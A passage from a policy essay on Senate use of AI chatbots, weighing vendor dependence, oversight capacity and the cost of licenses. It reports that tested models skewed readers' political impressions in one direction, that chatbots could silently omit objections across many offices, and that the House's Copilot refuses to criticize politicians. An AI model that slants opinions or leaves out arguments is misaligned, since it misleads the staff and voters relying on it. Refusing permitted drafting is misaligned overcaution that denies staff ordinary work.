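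But people can be attached to a product without deferring to the company that makes it. The Senate already relied on Microsoft for its email, and no public evidence shows that this has made senators reluctant to regulate Microsoft. The licenses may not be much of a gift, since the Senate Sergeant at Arms requested $2.8 million for them in fiscal 2027.

Defenders reply that several companies compete for this business. Competition protects the Senate from one company's price increase or outage, because most aides could move to another approved chatbot. It helps much less when the companies want the same thing. All three might prefer a weak liability law, and replacing ChatGPT with Gemini would not change that. Switching may not change the writing either. Röttger and colleagues found that the three models they tested distorted readers' impressions in the same direction on nearly every measure.

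A system that Congress owned might only partly solve this, because it would probably still run a model that a company had made. Legis1 notes that First Branch Forecast, a newsletter about Congress, has asked whether the legislature should own its AI tools instead of leaving its data and technology with large AI companies. Newlen made a similar case for the Library's platform, telling appropriators that without one "we will be left behind, as will Congress", according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026). Wilson's more modest proposal, that support agencies compare at least two products before committing to one, would cost far less.

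The Post contrasted chatbots with speechwriters, who "can be summoned or fired", though it acknowledged that aides have ghostwritten for members for almost as long as Congress has existed. Voters can still blame the senator for a bad paragraph, and the senator can still fire the aide who asked the chatbot for it. The Senate also has some power over the companies that most customers lack. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, attended a Senate committee hearing in May 2025.

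This reply works only if the aide reads and considers what the chatbot wrote. A human speechwriter can usually explain why a sentence is there, but an aide who pasted it in may not know. In Röttger and colleagues' main study, people edited the AI's version of their own political opinion only 23 percent of the time, and most of those edits were small. In a follow-up, warning people that AI tends to make opinions sound more extreme did not reliably lead them to edit more. At the Department for Business and Trade, staff spent less time checking emails written with Copilot in 51 percent of cases. Perhaps those emails had fewer mistakes, but the staff may also have trusted them too much.

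Chatbots also differ from ghostwriters in scale. A bad speechwriter affects one senator, but if a chatbot leaves out the same objection whenever anyone asks about a certain kind of bill, dozens of offices could miss it at once, each thinking it had reached its view independently. In the clearest known case of a chatbot restricting what Congress writes, the House's Copilot refuses to criticize politicians, and users can see the refusal. An aide would find it much harder to notice that a chatbot had left out an argument.

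### Keeping up with the executive branch

The strongest argument for accepting these risks is that the agencies Congress oversees use AI too. A person familiar with the House's operations told the Post that if Congress does not keep pace with them, "then we're not performing effective oversight". Congress also has fewer people to do that oversight. According to Noveck, committee staffs are about 40 percent smaller than in 1980, and the expert staff of CRS and Congress's other research and auditing agencies has shrunk by 45 percent since the mid-1970s.

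Those figures show that Congress needs more capacity, which it could also get by hiring. If 5,000 Senate employees each saved 26 minutes a day, the British estimate, the total would equal the work of about 270 people working eight-hour days. The gap between the diaries and the observed emails suggests the true saving could be a tenth of that, equal to the work of 27 people, about as many as the same $2.8 million could hire.

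Chatbots are most useful for oversight when an agency sends a committee thousands of pages and staff have to find the few that matter. Even a flawed summary can help, because an investigator will read the important pages anyway. Staff who use AI every day may also ask agencies better questions about it. But to find out why an agency's AI system rejected a veteran's claim, a committee needs the agency's records and someone qualified to test the system, and a chatbot license provides neither.
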